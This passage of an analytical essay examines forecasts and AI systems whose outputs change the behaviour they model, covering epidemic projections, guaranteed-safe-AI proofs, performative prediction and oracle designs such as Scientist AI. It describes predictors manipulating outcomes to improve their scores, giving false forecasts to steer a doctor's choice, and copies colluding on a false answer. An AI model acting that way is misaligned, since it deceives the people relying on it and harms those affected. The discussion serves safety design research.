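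Washington and Meltzer applied the CDC's Ebola model to Liberia's epidemic without separate measurements of how people had behaved. They adjusted the shares of patients in treatment units, in safer community settings and at home, and the risk of transmission in each, until the model matched the reported cases. This gave 20 percent in treatment units and 35 percent in community settings. If fewer cases had occurred, the same procedure could have produced larger shares, so the match does not show that isolation caused the decline in cases.

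They then moved all the isolated patients in the model back to their homes from 23 September onwards. This added about 9,100 cases by the end of October, for a total of about 15,300, compared with the original projection of 23,000 for that date. Even in the model, isolation after 23 September explains only a little over half of the gap between the projection and the outcome. The rest must come from earlier changes or from a projection that was too high.

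### Scoring the scenarios closest to events

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams of modellers to make projections for the same scenarios, usually four at a time, such as high or low vaccination combined with a more or less infectious variant. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined the 14 rounds of projections released between February 2021 and November 2022. They left out the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant, which happened in half of the rounds, on average after 22 weeks. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and variants. This left 292 weeks with one or two plausible scenarios each, or 31 percent of all scenario-weeks.

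The teams' combined projections were scored on how often the actual figure fell within the 95 percent range and on an error measure that also penalises wide ranges. An error ratio below 1 means the Hub did better than the alternative.

| Projection | Actual figure within 95 percent range | Error relative to assuming no change | Error relative to four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
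| Hospital admissions | 80% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

The Hub's ranges were too narrow, but those of a typical single team were much worse, containing the actual figure only about 40 percent of the time. The four-week forecasts had the advantage of more recent data for most of the period. The Hub also struggled to predict turning points. It correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing, and it predicted only 24 percent of the increases.

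If the models are sound, projections based on the most realistic assumptions should be the most accurate. This was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues suggest that in the other 18, the Hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

Their evaluation provides the least evidence about behaviour. Three rounds included scenarios for restrictions and other protective measures, but no suitable data showed which scenario was closest to reality. The Hub did worst during the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues mention several likely reasons, including changes in behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The behavioural explanation may be right, but without a measurement of contacts it cannot count in the models' favour. Howerton and colleagues recommend rerunning the projections with inputs based on later data.

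### Checking the steps in between

A model that predicts deaths also predicts contacts, infections and hospital admissions. Checking these separately can expose errors that cancel out in the death forecast. It can also show whether a fall in reported cases reflects a real decline in infections. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) recommends modelling disease surveillance as part of the epidemic, partly because reported cases may fall when frightened people avoid being tested.

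In *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014) checked the decline in the county around Monrovia, Liberia's capital, using three sets of records from different organisations. After peaks in September, admissions of Ebola patients to treatment units fell by 73 percent, positive laboratory tests by 58 percent and the number of bodies collected by 53 percent. A survey in October found no sign that secret burials had increased, as they might have if families who objected to cremation were hiding bodies. An error in one set of records would not explain why all three fell together. The records show that the epidemic had shrunk, but not why.

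Phone data can help explain such changes, but only where movement is a good guide to infectious contact. *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared models with and without such data in 122 countries. Movement closely followed changes in transmission in much of Western Europe and North America, but not in several countries in West Africa and the Arabian Peninsula.

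*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to predict how people will adapt their contacts, and tests these predictions as well as forecasts of hospital admissions. When policy changed little, the behaviour predictions were within 3 percent of a later estimate for up to two weeks. Actual admissions fell within the system's 95 percent ranges 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 to 82.7 percent for other methods. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the government tightened restrictions after the system had assumed that existing policy would continue. The test used an earlier wave, which the language model's training text may have covered.

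### Comparing places that received different forecasts

To measure how much a forecast changed an epidemic, researchers need to compare people who received it with similar people who did not. Suppose that 40 towns each have 1,000 cases and a reproduction number of 2, and a health agency randomly chooses 20 of them to receive the forecast of 32,000 cases. Contacts fall by 60 percent in those towns and by 35 percent in the others, where people see only the disease.

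The fifth generation contains about 330 cases in a town that received the forecast and about 3,700 in one that did not. The forecast prevents about 3,400 cases per town, but most of the difference between 32,000 and 330 comes from caution that people would have shown anyway. Before-and-after figures from a single town cannot separate the two effects.

Such trials are difficult to run. A striking forecast soon reaches the national news, infected people travel between towns, and withholding a warning could lead to deaths. An agency could instead release local forecasts a few days apart in random order. If it issues alerts whenever local cases pass a threshold, researchers could use that threshold as they used the risk cutoff in Wisconsin. They would still need to measure contacts in both groups, because cases might differ for other reasons. The result also might not apply to the next epidemic,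 when people may remember that the predicted 32,000 cases never occurred and reduce their contacts by less.

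## Whether an AI that acts on a verified social model invalidates it

Engineers who want to prove an AI system safe before they switch it on need a model of how people behave. People will react to the system once it is running, so the proof has to account for those reactions in advance. Epidemiologists, by contrast, can argue after an epidemic about whether a forecast failed because people reacted to it or because the model was bad.

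### The guaranteed safe AI scheme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

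They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

Under their definition, the world model should also cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should include more possibilities than can occur. A proof that ignored an important human reaction would therefore fall short of their own standard, though that standard is hard to meet.

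Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest a nondeterministic model, which lists each person's possible behaviours without giving their probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every listed behaviour. Engineers could model the machinery precisely and the people loosely within the same proof.

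Dalrymple and colleagues also tell readers to assume that conditions will change after deployment, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. If they get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to show the limits of testing, but a world model fitted to data from the same million miles would have the same weakness.

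### Reactions to an act and to a rule

Suppose an AI system controls the traffic signals on the road to a hospital. The safety specification requires that the road never carry more than 1,200 cars an hour, so that ambulances can get through. In years of records, it has never carried more than 1,000. The engineers put that maximum into the world model, and the verifier proves that the road will stay within the limit whatever signal timings the system chooses.

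When the system turns a light red, drivers stop. This doesn't invalidate the model, because the action is one of its inputs and the model already describes how drivers respond. The same is true if the system closes a lane and the model correctly predicts how many drivers will turn off into the next street.

But suppose the new timings shorten the journey by 6 minutes. Over the following weeks, 300 drivers who used to take other roads notice this and switch. The road now carries 1,300 cars an hour, and ambulances get stuck. The proof contains no logical error, but the system has made one of its premises false by acting on it. (A system that only published travel times could attract the same drivers.)

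The formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give makes this kind of reaction easy to miss. A policy rule π gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The world model is a function

*m*(*s*, *a*),

which takes the current state of the world *s* and an action *a*, and returns a set of probability distributions for the next state and for what the system will observe. The rule π is not an input. If a light turns green in a given state, the model makes the same prediction whether the green light is part of a new scheme that drivers have come to rely on or a one-off.

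Engineers can often solve this by including people's expectations in the state. In the road example, *s* could include how long drivers think the journey takes, and each trip would update that estimate. The reaction to the rule then becomes a series of reactions to individual trips, which *m* can describe. Drivers who read about the scheme in a newspaper before it begins are harder to allow for. Their expectations on the first day depend on π, so the engineers need a different starting state for each rule they want to check.

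Researchers who work on world models for other purposes have noticed the same difficulty. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 works, divides the worlds that AI systems have to model into physical, digital, social and scientific ones, and names reflexivity as one of two properties that distinguish the social world. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a world model meant to block harmful outputs must include the human social world, since AI systems can have unforeseen consequences there as much as in the physical world.

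### Reactions to the proof and to other copies

People may also react to the proof itself, because many of them would hear about it. Dalrymple and colleagues want outsiders to be able to audit specifications, and they hope proof certificates will help parties cooperate even when they don't trust each other.

A published proof, like a public forecast, has to remain correct after people react to it. Suppose a company publishes two proofs about its self-driving cars. The first shows that a car will always stop for a pedestrian who steps out at least 20 metres ahead. The second shows that sudden braking will injure at most two passengers a year if pedestrians step out as often as they do now. Pedestrians who learn of the first result have less reason to wait at the kerb. If they start stepping out more often, the second proof may fail, while the first still holds because it doesn't depend on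 how often they step out.

A proof about one system may also fail when many copies run at once. Suppose a side street can safely take 300 vehicles an hour and normally carries 200. Ten delivery firms each use a copy of the same routing system to direct 50 vans. Each copy comes with a proof that its vans will not overload the street, since 200 + 50 is less than 300. But all ten copies send their vans down the street because it is the fastest route, and 700 vehicles arrive. Each proof is valid relative to its world model, but that model wrongly assumes that other traffic will stay at 200 vehicles an hour.

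Limiting each firm to 10 vans an hour on that street would keep the total at 300. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to build proofs about large systems from proofs about their components, using contracts that state how the components interact. The van limit could serve as such a contract, but someone would have to enforce it on rival firms.

Some specifications avoid these problems because they concern only what a machine does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Someone who wants to make one of those pathogens might react by looking for an older synthesizer. That would defeat the purpose of the safeguard, but the proof would still be correct because it contained no prediction about what people would do.

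### Including the reaction in the proof

In the road example, 6 minutes saved attracted 300 cars, or 50 for each minute. If the engineers know this, they can replace the fixed figure of 1,000 with

cars per hour = 1,000 + 50 × minutes saved.

The road stays within its limit of 1,200 cars as long as the system saves drivers no more than 4 minutes. If the engineers choose timings that save 3 minutes, the model predicts 1,150 cars, and 1,150 come. The system acts on a verified model of people who react to it, and the model remains correct, but drivers save 3 minutes instead of 6.

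Before the system starts, however, nobody knows that each minute will attract exactly 50 cars. A nondeterministic model would give only an upper limit, and the proof would have to hold for every number up to it. How much the system can do would depend on how cautiously the engineers set that limit.

| Most cars that each minute saved might attract | Most minutes the system can save under the proof |
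|---|---|
| 0 (reaction left out) | 6, the most it is able to save |
| 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 |
| No limit | 0 |

The proof in the first row allows timings that overload the road. The one in the last row is sound but useless, because it rules out any improvement. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warned about this second problem in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Engineers who verify computer chips or device drivers often use models that allow more behaviours than can really occur. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues thought it might be impossible to list everything such a model should include. They also expected verification with a very permissive model to produce so many false failures that it would be useless in practice. In the road example, a false failure would be a warning that 5,000 drivers might switch roads to save one minute.

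A physical change to the road could make the reaction matter less. If a barrier stops cars from entering after the first 1,200 each hour, the limit holds however many drivers want to use the road. A bank that stops paying after a fixed number of withdrawals protects itself from a run in the same way. But if 1,300 drivers arrive each hour, a queue will form at the barrier and may block another street. The proof doesn't cover that street unless the specification mentions it.

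If drivers' choices also depend on what they expect other drivers to do, the model may have several self-consistent outcomes, as the Diamond-Dybvig model of bank runs does, and the proof must cover all of them.

### An error rate that depends on the rule

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and they give a simple formula to allow for it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps. A rule that is safe relative to the model will then be safe in the real world with probability at least

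(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, this gives 0.37. The true probability may be much higher, because the model can be wrong at some step without anyone being harmed. But to guarantee a probability of 0.99 over 1,000 steps, the engineers would need an *ε* of about 1 in 100,000.

For the formula to hold, *ε* must also limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If *ε* limits only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − *nε*, which is zero in this example.

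Now suppose people notice the rule after 200 steps and change their behaviour, which raises the error rate to 0.005. The guaranteed probability becomes

0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.995⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.015.

The formula is still correct, since it requires an *ε* that is high enough for the whole period. The engineers' mistake was to estimate *ε* from data collected before the system was running. Lucas wrote *θ*(*λ*) to show that people's behaviour depends on the government's rule. The engineers should likewise write *ε*(π), because the model's error rate may depend on the rule they are trying to prove safe.

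This matters most when a computer searches for the best rule that passes verification. If the world model omits the reaction, the verifier accepts both the timings that save 3 minutes and those that save 6, and the search selects the 6-minute timings because they look better. Those timings attract the most extra cars, which makes the model least accurate for them. A model that is accurate for most rules can therefore still be badly wrong about the one the search selects.

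### Improvements that become losses

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, studied this kind of failure in AI agents that repeatedly propose changes to their own strategies. A verifier scores the proposed changes, and the agent adopts the highest-scoring one. The verifier is a lightweight performance test rather than a proof of safety, but it can fail for the same reason. Its score may not reflect how the surroundings will respond to the new strategy.

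They show with a small mathematical example that a verifier can be accurate on average and still approve harmful changes. Suppose there are 101 strategies, worth 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The verifier values all of them correctly except two neighbours, whose values it swaps, so its average error is only about 0.0002. But if the agent always proposes moving from the better of those two strategies to the worse one, the verifier approves a harmful change every time.

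A limit on the verifier's error that holds for every strategy does give protection. If each strategy's score is off by no more than some amount, the difference between two scores is off by no more than twice that amount. Any change that the verifier scores as a larger improvement than that must be a real improvement. In the road example, the engineers would need a limit on the model's error that holds for the new timings as well as the old ones.

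Wang and colleagues then simulated 30 cases each of two simple poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and a repeated game in which players can gain by cooperating. In every case, the agent could keep its current strategy or choose from a fixed list of changes. The researchers compared the verifier's scores with the results after the other players had responded. In 51 of the 90 cases, none of the options the verifier ranked best was among those that turned out best.

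In another set of 30 Leduc cases, Wang and colleagues measured how often changes that the verifier had scored as improvements made the agent's results worse. On average, 2.5 percent of these changes did so when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7 percent did when opponents had eight. A trial that gave opponents little time to adapt could therefore have made the verifier look reliable.

The experiments were simulations with computer programs as opponents, so the percentages don't measure how often people would turn an improvement into a loss. In poker, an opponent gains by exploiting a change in strategy, whereas the drivers who overload the hospital road don't mean to. The experiments also measured performance rather than compliance with a safety specification. They do show that a verifier can go from rarely misleading to wrong about half the time without itself changing.

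Wang and colleagues also propose a method for when resources are too limited to test every possible change realistically, which is to test those whose results are most likely to alter the final choice. In a driving simulator where four of eight possible changes could be tested, the method's final choice fell short of the best one by 0.0055 on average, compared with 0.0435 when the four were picked at random. But the method made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and the main results were inconclusive in the cooperation game and in a second driving simulator.

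### Changing the rule in small steps

Engineers can also change the rule gradually to limit how much people react. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for a self-driving car near a pedestrian. It uses conformal prediction, which turns recorded prediction errors into a safety margin that holds with a chosen probability. The usual guarantee assumes that new data resemble the recorded data, but pedestrians may cross differently if the car starts to accelerate harder, and the old margin may then be too small.

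The method begins with a plan cautious enough to be safe. Suppose the car allows for pedestrians straying up to 2 metres from their predicted paths. The engineers record 1,000 pedestrians reacting to this plan and want a margin that will cover at least 95 percent of future pedestrians, with 99 percent confidence. Under the method's formula, they need the distance that 99.8 percent of the recorded pedestrians stayed within, say 1.2 metres.

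The engineers now want to change how the car drives. Suppose they know that changing its controls by one unit moves a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres. A change of 0.4 units then moves the path by at most 0.2 metres, so a margin of 1.4 metres is safe for the new plan. That is still less than the original 2 metres, so the car can drive more efficiently. The engineers then record pedestrians again under the new plan and repeat the process.

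*Performative Risk Control* (2025) applies a similar idea to predictive models. Suppose the risk of a harmful error must stay below 5 percent, and people's reactions to each unit of change in the model can raise that risk by at most 2 percentage points. A change of half a unit could add 1 point, so the model's operator should make it only if the risk estimated from data gathered under the current model is no higher than 4 percent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise adds an allowance for the next policy, because a margin calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy.

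*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) builds on performative prediction. Its method recalibrates the margin after each round of reactions, aiming for one that no longer changes. As with repeated retraining, the margin settles if the other agents react weakly enough to each new margin. In simulations with two or three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent compared with other methods based on conformal prediction.

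These methods replace a complete model of people with a limit on how strongly people react. This is simpler, but someone still has to know the limit, and it has to hold even for abrupt reactions, as when pedestrians all start stepping out once they realise that the car always gives way. Slow reactions cause a different problem. If drivers take six months to become more aggressive around self-driving cars, measurements taken a week after each change to the cars will miss the effect, and the engineers may make 25 more changes before it appears.

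Small changes have a further advantage if people don't notice them, as with Leeper and Zha's modest interventions by a central bank. But an AI system's designers may not be able to rely on this, because people can learn the rule from a published proof.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Seshia and colleagues recommend basing proofs on assumptions that the system can check while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. They note that switching a system off isn't always safe, since a moving car still needs a controller. With such a monitor, engineers no longer have to prove that people will behave as expected, only that the backup will take over in time if people stop doing so.

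Sensors on the hospital road could count the cars and trigger a return to the old signal timings when the limit is near. But the old timings have to be safe for the traffic that the AI system has created, because drivers who have changed their habits won't all leave on the day the signals slow down. If the switch happens at 1,300 cars, the old timings will have to handle 1,300 cars, and nobody has proved that they can.

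An earlier warning helps if people react slowly. If traffic grows by 30 cars an hour each week, it will reach 1,100 after a little over three weeks and 1,200 after nearly seven. A warning at 1,100 therefore leaves about three weeks to make the road less attractive. If a newspaper reports the faster journey and all 300 drivers switch to the road on the same morning, the warning leaves no time to act.

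Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a system run only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This shortens the period that each proof has to cover. Over 100 steps, the probability guaranteed by their formula is 0.90 when *ε* is 0.001, and still 0.61 if reactions have raised *ε* to 0.005. Engineers can also update the world model at each renewal with data on how people have reacted.

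Renewing the proof can bring back time inconsistency, because a system that chooses a new plan at each renewal may drop its earlier promises. Engineers could prevent this by writing those promises into the specification for each new proof.

### Critics and defenders of the scheme

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some of the proposals need models far beyond current science, and that one example would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. Modelling people may not be as hard as modelling biology, but the road example shows that even one unknown number can determine whether a proof is useful. Dalrymple and colleagues expected better theorem provers to make verification easier, but they would not help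 with this problem, because the proof about the road was already valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. This is correct, but the table for the hospital road shows how quickly the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. Seshia, who had warned about overly permissive models, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the scheme's supporters know about this problem.

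They also argue that if an AI system is capable enough to threaten humanity, it must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing where people's reactions matter, because a system can carry out a plan by watching how people react and adjusting, while a proof has to cover their possible reactions in advance. Even if the system contains an accurate model of people, human auditors may be unable to understand or check that model.

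Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states its assumptions so that others can challenge them. An auditor who reads that the hospital road never carries more than 1,000 cars an hour can ask whether that will still be true when the journey is 6 minutes shorter. If the engineers had only tested the new signals for a day, they would have relied on the same assumption without writing it down.

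But the list may still omit the most important assumption. The engineers wrote down the figure of 1,000, but not that it would stay the same under any signal timings. They assumed this when they left drivers' expectations out of the model. To find such omissions, an auditor has to ask whether each number that describes people would change once those people knew what the system does.

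## AI systems that only predict, and the choice among self-fulfilling answers

Some researchers propose building AI that only answers questions, called oracle AI, so that they don't have to prove that an acting system is safe. A current version is Scientist AI, a project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into the range of actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They want to build a system with high intelligence and very little of the other two.

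An oracle's answers still affect the world once people read them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI gives a run a probability of *p*, the actual chance of one becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate if printed, but the bank is much safer if the newspaper prints 10 percent.

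### Scoring a forecast that changes the outcome

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if forecasters get their best average score only by reporting what they believe. Squared error is one such rule. For someone who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, the average loss is

- 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a report of 70 percent,
- 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 for a report of 90 percent.

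This works because the report has no effect on the rain. As in the earlier coin example, a forecaster who can influence an event may improve the score by making the event more certain. Under squared error, the bank example gives these results:

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
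| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It is slightly wrong, and it nearly always ruins the bank. Even among the three forecasts that come true, 10 and 90 percent score equally well, so choosing by score doesn't favour the bank's survival.

Having only one self-consistent forecast does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast would come true and a different one scores better. The red coins, whose stable forecast was 75 percent and whose optimal forecast was 83.3 percent, are an example for squared error. The best forecast in such a case, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, satisfies

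*p* − actual chance = *k*(2*p* − 1)/2,

where *k* is how much the actual chance rises for each point added to the forecast. For the coins, *k* is 0.2 and the gap is nearly 7 percentage points. It vanishes only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such coincidences have probability zero when the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

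If designers know a limit on how much a forecast can influence the outcome, they can build a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions that brings the best report as close as they like to a self-consistent one. No rule can guarantee this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Designers can also retrain the system repeatedly. In the bank example, the forecast then settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent and at 90 percent if it starts above. The final forecast is accurate in both cases, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

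### How a system could come to use its influence

A system that learns only from past events can't change those events, so its training does not directly reward influence, though other parts of its development might. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. For example, a service that recommends articles can improve its results by learning what its users like or by changing who its users are. Designers want only the first. The incentive to change the users may have no effect under one training method but affect the system's behavior when engineers switch to another.

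Krueger tested this with small artificial problems. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of actions, sometimes used the unintended method. So did meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns. Both passed with a change Krueger designed to prevent this.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) lists other ways a predictive system could come to influence outcomes. The system might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or training on historical data might produce behaviour that changes once the system can affect outcomes. Competition could also select for systems that influence outcomes. Suppose newspapers try several forecasting systems and keep whichever has the lowest loss on live questions. In the bank example, a system that always forecasts a run with certainty will beat one that correctly forecasts a 10 percent chance, even if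 nobody at the newspapers or the AI company wants banks to fail.

### Predictors that compete

Hudson's remedy starts with a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the reader's choice of action, they have no further influence once that choice is fixed. The problem is that they can still influence which action the reader chooses.

Suppose treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures a quarter. A doctor asks an AI about both and picks the one with the higher forecast. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports honestly, the doctor chooses A and the average score is −0.69. If it says that A cures only 20 percent, the doctor chooses B, whose results are easier to predict, and the average score improves to −0.56. Nobody discovers the false forecast, because no patient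 receives A. (The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single predictor.)

Hudson scores each of two or more predictors by subtracting the others' average score from its own. The doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one predictor falsely forecasts that A cures 20 percent of patients and the other honestly forecasts 50 percent, the doctor chooses A, and the first predictor scores 0.22 less than the second. A predictor would gain nothing by steering the doctor to B, because two honest forecasts for B get the same score and so cancel out. Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts, the doctor chooses the better treatment and has honest forecasts for it. No other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike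 can achieve this.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and tries only to maximize its own score. If both predictors say that A cures 20 percent, both score zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could raise its score by changing its forecast, but two copies of a system with some shared aim would lose nothing by both keeping to the false forecast.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish, so a forecast of a poor lunch can still lead the professor to order a cheap dish. The problem is much worse for the bank, where the list would have to cover what thousands of depositors might do.

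Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Without competition, forecasts across all the actions at first became more accurate, then less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both the forecasts' accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

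### Asking about an answer that nobody reads

Developers could also remove the incentive by asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. They could withhold some answers from readers and score the system only on those, so influencing readers would never improve its score.

Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked will read it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks the oracle how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will also see the answer. Without an answer, the chance is 40 percent. If the oracle reports 40 percent, people work less hard and invest less, and the chance falls to 31 percent. Updating the answer to 31 lowers the chance to 23, and further updates take it towards 10.

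The objection is right if the founder wants a forecast. An answer that assumes nobody reads the report can still be a useful warning, like an epidemic projection that assumes nobody changes their behaviour.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking instead what the probability would be if the system answered *q*. Asking this for many values of *q* traces out the reaction function, including the effect of reading the answer. They say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. This is difficult partly because the founder gets only one answer, so no one can observe what would have happened after the others. If several values of *q* would come true, someone or something still has to choose among them.

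### Reporting a set of probabilities

Suppose that in the startup example, 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true if announced. The 80 is unstable, because a slightly lower answer would push the probability down towards 10 and a slightly higher one would push it up towards 90. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is making a choice about the founder's future, and the question gives it no basis for that choice. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit this discretion. The proposed remedy is to report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance.

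A founder who hears a set may act on only part of it. A pessimist told "10 to 40 percent" might plan for 10. Heitzig therefore requires the set *C* to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers acting on some part of it:

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

Here *C*′ is the part they act on and *f*(*C*′) is the resulting chance of success. An empty part counts as no answer, so *f*(*C*′) is 40 percent when *C*′ is empty. Several sets may meet the requirement, but by a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle has to report that one.

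We can build the set starting from nothing. If the oracle gives no answer, the result is 40 percent, so 40 belongs in the set. If readers act on 40, the result is 31, so 31 belongs too. Readers might then act on 31 alone, which leads to 23, or on both numbers together, which leads to 27. Repeating this gives every value from 10 to about 26 percent, plus scattered points up to 40. If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is 10 to 40 percent.

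This answer leaves out 80 and 90, so the founder never learns that a confident forecast would have come true. Heitzig offers a second rule, which includes every single number that would come true if announced. It gives 10 to 90 percent, which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but says very little. Heitzig also assumes that ambiguity unsettles people and pulls the result back towards 40 percent, with these effects:

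| What the oracle reports | Chance of success if people act on the whole report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 10 to 40% | 22% |
| 10 to 90% | 41% |

A range that wide doesn't help a founder decide whether to give up a job. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people and wants to remove only the oracle's choice among answers. In this example, removing that choice leaves the startup less than half as likely to succeed as it would have been with the equally accurate answer of 90 percent.

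The rule also leaves room for error or manipulation, because the oracle has to estimate *f*. If it estimated the chance at 85 percent instead of 40 when no answer is given, the interval would run from 85 to 90. The whole report can therefore depend on an estimate about a situation that will not occur, since the founder has already asked. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to reports that nobody makes.

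### The Scientist AI design in 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from the Scaffold, ordinary code that decides what to publish. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset in which most text appears as a record of who said what. Training moves it towards the probabilities that Bayesian statistics would assign given those data. Nobody may reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its published answers caused. That rules out the newspapers' contest, though later outcomes may enter the data for a future training run.

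Before publishing an answer *q*, the Scaffold checks whether the Predictor would still give *q* on the assumption that *q* will be published. This condition for a correct public forecast dates from 1954. If several answers pass, the Scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If none passes, it can choose the answer that comes closest to passing.

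For the bank, this criterion selects 10 percent over 60 and 90, which seems better than reporting a range. For the startup, it gives no answer until someone decides whether a failed company counts as harm. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits to the least about the future. Heitzig offers the set rule as a way to do that. But when one accurate answer ruins a bank and another saves it, ignoring the difference is hard to defend. However, an open preference for less harm turns the oracle into a means of steering events, so its safety depends on who writes the criteria.

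The Scaffold also withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds with no answer. This rule treats silence as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The bank could be such a case if a newspaper that printed a forecast every day suddenly stopped.

Their main theorem says that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. In practice, nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their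 illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor misjudges 100 messages to each. If each error independently had a 1 percent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem does not assume independence, and errors about people's reactions may be far from independent. A Predictor that underestimates how strongly depositors respond to forecasts could make the same mistake about every bank. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, but such a mistake could still cause bank runs.

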